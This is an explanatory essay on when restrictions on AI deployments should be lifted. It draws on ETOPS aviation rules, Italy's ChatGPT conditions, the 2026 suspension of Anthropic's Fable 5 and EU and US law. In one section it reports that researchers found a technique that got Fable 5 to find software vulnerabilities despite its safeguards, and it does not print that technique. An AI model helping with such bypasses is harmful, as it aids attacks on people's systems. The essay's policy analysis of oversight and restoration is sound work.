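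Microsoft's version had some weaknesses. Microsoft raised the daily and per-conversation limits together, which probably did little harm because the suspected fault depended on the length of a single conversation. But in early March it also introduced a choice of conversational styles, which could affect the tone of every reply. It also didn't publish a maximum rate of disturbing replies to be met before each increase. By mid-March the per-conversation limit had reached the length at which Microsoft had found the problem, so from then on users relied on the changes to the model for protection rather than on the limit.

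### How aviation ties range to engine failures

A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine over the ocean has to reach an airport with its remaining engine. The rules for extended twin-engine operations (ETOPS) limit how far away that airport may be. The limit is a diversion time, meaning how long the aircraft would take to get there on one engine in still air.

Until 1985, American regulators generally required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport. They began to allow 120 minutes that year and 180 minutes in 1988. An airline seeking approval for 180 minutes normally had to operate at 120 for about a year first, so the 120-minute stage was a hold point with a minimum period of operation.

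The permitted time depends on how often the engines shut down in flight. The table gives the American thresholds, in shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours.

| Permitted diversion time | Highest rate for the aircraft type, across all airlines | Rate at which a single airline must investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 once airlines have made required modifications | 0.05 |
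| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Both rates are averages over many months of flying. A type that qualifies through its service record needs at least 250,000 engine hours. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours, that would include about five shutdowns, so regulators are measuring events that occur.

For the longer diversion times, the threshold for approving the aircraft type is stricter than the one that makes an airline investigate. This resembles the gap between the thresholds for widening and cutting scope, but it exists partly because one airline flies fewer hours, so its rate is noisier. An airline that crosses its threshold has to look for common causes and report to the regulator within 30 days. It doesn't automatically lose its permission, but the regulator can then cut the diversion time.

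At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance that one of two engines shuts down during an eight-hour flight is about 1 in 3,100. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on about 1 flight in 52 million. Halving the shutdown rate makes a double failure four times rarer, which is why the scheme can then allow a longer diversion.

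In April 2018 the independence assumption no longer held for some Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines, which power many Boeing 787s. Compressor blades in the Package C version could vibrate at high thrust and crack. If one engine failed, the pilots would run the other at high thrust for hours, which could crack its blades. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore cut the permitted diversion time for the affected aircraft from 330 minutes to 140.

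After several failures in service, the regulator acted on an explanation of how the second engine could fail, without waiting for the average failure rate to reach a threshold. A scheme modeled on ETOPS that used only the table would leave out this kind of decision. The restriction was also well targeted, since the aircraft could still fly routes closer to airports and 787s with other engines were unaffected.

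### What an AI operator would need to copy ETOPS

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of diversion time is how long it may work before a person checks what it has done. A mistake does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. For example, an operator could allow one hour between checks if the agent makes fewer than one harmful mistake per 1,000 hours, and eight hours if it makes fewer than one per 10,000 hours.

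The hours would be the easiest requirement to meet. A thousand agents working around the clock accumulate 30,000 agent-hours in 30 hours, which is enough for 95% confidence in the stricter rate if none of them makes a harmful mistake.

- A failure that everyone counts in the same way. An engine shutdown is hard to overlook, but a harmful mistake by an agent may go unnoticed unless somebody audits a sample of its work.
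- Pooled reports. ETOPS uses data from every airline that flies a type. Companies that run the same model would have to report their failures and hours to one body, including failures that embarrass them.
- A stable version. An engine design stays in service for decades with controlled modifications, while a developer may replace a model within months.
- A check for shared causes. If a person is the backup, the operator needs to know whether the situations that confuse the agent also fool the person. If another copy of the same model is the backup, the two will probably make many of the same mistakes.
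- An authority that can shorten the permitted time for everyone.

A single company could run a private version now, using its own definitions and audits. It would work best for frequent failures that are easy to recognise and undo. The obstacles to promoting an agent based on its track record would remain for irreversible actions.

### Who should decide

| Who approves | Main advantage | Main weakness | Decisions that suit them |
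|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Knows the system and can act within hours | Its targets may depend on the restored feature | Mild, reversible faults, under criteria set beforehand |
| Internal safety board | Can see confidential data and overrule the product team | Works for the same company | Serious faults that the company found and restricted itself |
| Regulator | Can protect people who never agreed to the risk | Often depends on the company for data, and may lack specialists | Restrictions that it ordered, or risks to the public |
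| Outside assessor | Can check the evidence without running the product | The company may choose it, pay it and limit what it sees | Advice on the evidence, before someone else decides |

Having one body judge the evidence and another decide whether to restore a deployment makes it harder for one interested party to control both. O'Brien and colleagues describe in a footnote how this works when a vaccine trial stops because a participant has fallen ill. An independent safety board investigates and recommends that the trial restart, stay stopped or start slowly with more testing. Regulators then accept the recommendation or ask for more information. This process can be slow, as when AstraZeneca needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could continue one of its COVID-19 trials.

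A company could copy this on a smaller scale. Its engineers would assemble the evidence, an outside tester would try to make the repaired system fail, and a safety board such as Waymo's would decide. The outside tester's report should go directly to the board so the product team can't soften it.

### Italy's conditions for ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority objected that OpenAI hadn't properly told people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for training on it, and didn't check users' ages. It was also concerned that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people.

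On April 12 it published a list of what OpenAI had to do, with dates.

| Deadline in 2023 | Condition |
|---|---|
| April 30 | Publish a clear notice about data use, and show it to Italian users before they sign up |
| April 30 | Rely on consent or legitimate interest, and not on a contract, as the legal basis for training |
| April 30 | Let people, including those who don't use ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and ask for errors about them to be corrected or erased |
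| April 30 | Ask users to confirm their age before they enter |
| May 15 | Begin a public information campaign, agreed with the authority |
| May 31 | Submit a plan for real age checks, to be running by September 30 |

OpenAI restored the service on April 28, about four weeks after the block. The list let both the company and the public know what would end the restriction, which is more than most regulators in earlier cases offered. It also separated the measures required at reopening from those that could come later. The weak point was the age check, which a child could pass until September by giving a false answer.

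An official could check most of these conditions by visiting the website. None required ChatGPT to make fewer false statements about people, and the right to have errors erased helps only those who discover them. Conditions like these are suitable when the problem is a missing notice or form, but a regulator worried about how often a model is wrong would have to add a test with a pass mark.

### Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's release hold

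The American government gave much less guidance when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality.

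The concern was apparently that Amazon researchers had found a technique for getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Export controls were an odd response, because the technique would work just as well for an American. Anthropic also argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without the technique. If that is right, the suspension removed a useful product and did little to reduce the danger.

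Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the federal testing body CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on June 30. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the filter handles new techniques. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. It was sensible to have a technical body check the repair, but without a published standard, another developer couldn't learn from the case what it would have to show.

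Access returned gradually. The government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and Fable 5 came back to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5, which is better at hacking than Fable 5, remained limited to trusted partners, according to Schenck (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it did further testing.

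This hold is separate from a training delay that Amodei announced the same day. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic can extend that delay. The release hold depends on a condition instead of a date, which is the better design for a hold point because waiting six weeks doesn't improve a filter. However, Amodei's quoted statement gives no pass mark, and Anthropic will judge whether its own filters meet the standard.

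Outsiders may be able to see more of that judgment than before. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". These evaluators would be a better check on the hold if Anthropic let them publish whether they agreed with its eventual decision to lift it.

### Duties to correct or withdraw

The EU's AI Act sets the clearest legal duties. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit and medical devices. An organisation that uses such a system must suspend it if it has reason to believe the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties start on December 2, 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated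 products.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can already require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Act is less specific about returning a system to use. A corrected system has to meet the ordinary requirements again, and if the repair counts as a substantial modification, it needs a new conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses, the provider may carry out that assessment itself and so approve its own repair, although the authorities can challenge the assessment afterwards.

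American state laws mostly require disclosure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the two main ones. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a framework, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law sets up a procedure for withdrawing a model or approving its return.

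The duty to follow the framework could still matter if a developer promises in it to restore a withdrawn model only after an outside test, because breaking that promise could break the law. This gives developers a reason to leave such promises out, so legislators who want restoration criteria should require them explicitly. Driverless cars are the exception among American AI systems, because California's DMV both orders the restriction and decides when to lift it, though its rules set no numerical standard.

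### Pressure to restore early, and reasons never to restore

Commercial pressure to restore early is strongest when competitors are close behind. Lotz reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The benefits of waiting are harder to see, because nobody can point to the accident that a longer test prevented.

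Commercial pressure may not always favor restoring a system quickly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. Investors may have seen caution as a sign of a valuable model or a lower risk of scandal, or they may have been reacting to something else; one morning's trading isn't enough to tell. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices also attract staff, which pushes competitors to copy them. That may help a company with a strong reputation through a short delay, but it is less likely to help a small company whose only product is offline.

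Compensation can also reduce the pressure directly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool their losses in a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do, so a company that withdraws a model recovers part of the cost. The club would need rules against members taking careless risks at the others' expense. It should also pay for the time a proper test takes and then stop, because further payments would remove the reason to finish the repair.

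A regulator has nearly the opposite incentives. An official who lifts a restriction may get blamed for the next crash but will rarely get credit for the extra trips people can take. A company's safety team can be in the same position. Managers can also forget a restriction on a minor feature because no one has the job of removing it.

ETOPS grew out of a restriction of this kind. The American 60-minute rule dated from 1953, when airliners had piston engines. Jet engines proved far more reliable, but twin-engine aircraft remained under the limit until 1985. Some of that caution was reasonable, because regulators needed to know about fires and electrical failures as well as engines. But 32 years was a long time to keep the limit, which forced airlines to fly indirect routes or use aircraft with more engines.

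A restriction should have an expiry date. To extend it, the operator or regulator has to renew it and give a reason, such as a test that the system still fails. If the fault could kill someone and the date is missed, the restriction should stay in place and a more senior person should be alerted, so that an oversight doesn't put a dangerous system back into service. It also helps to name one person who must propose lifting the restriction once the evidence allows, and to tell that person how many trips or requests it has blocked.
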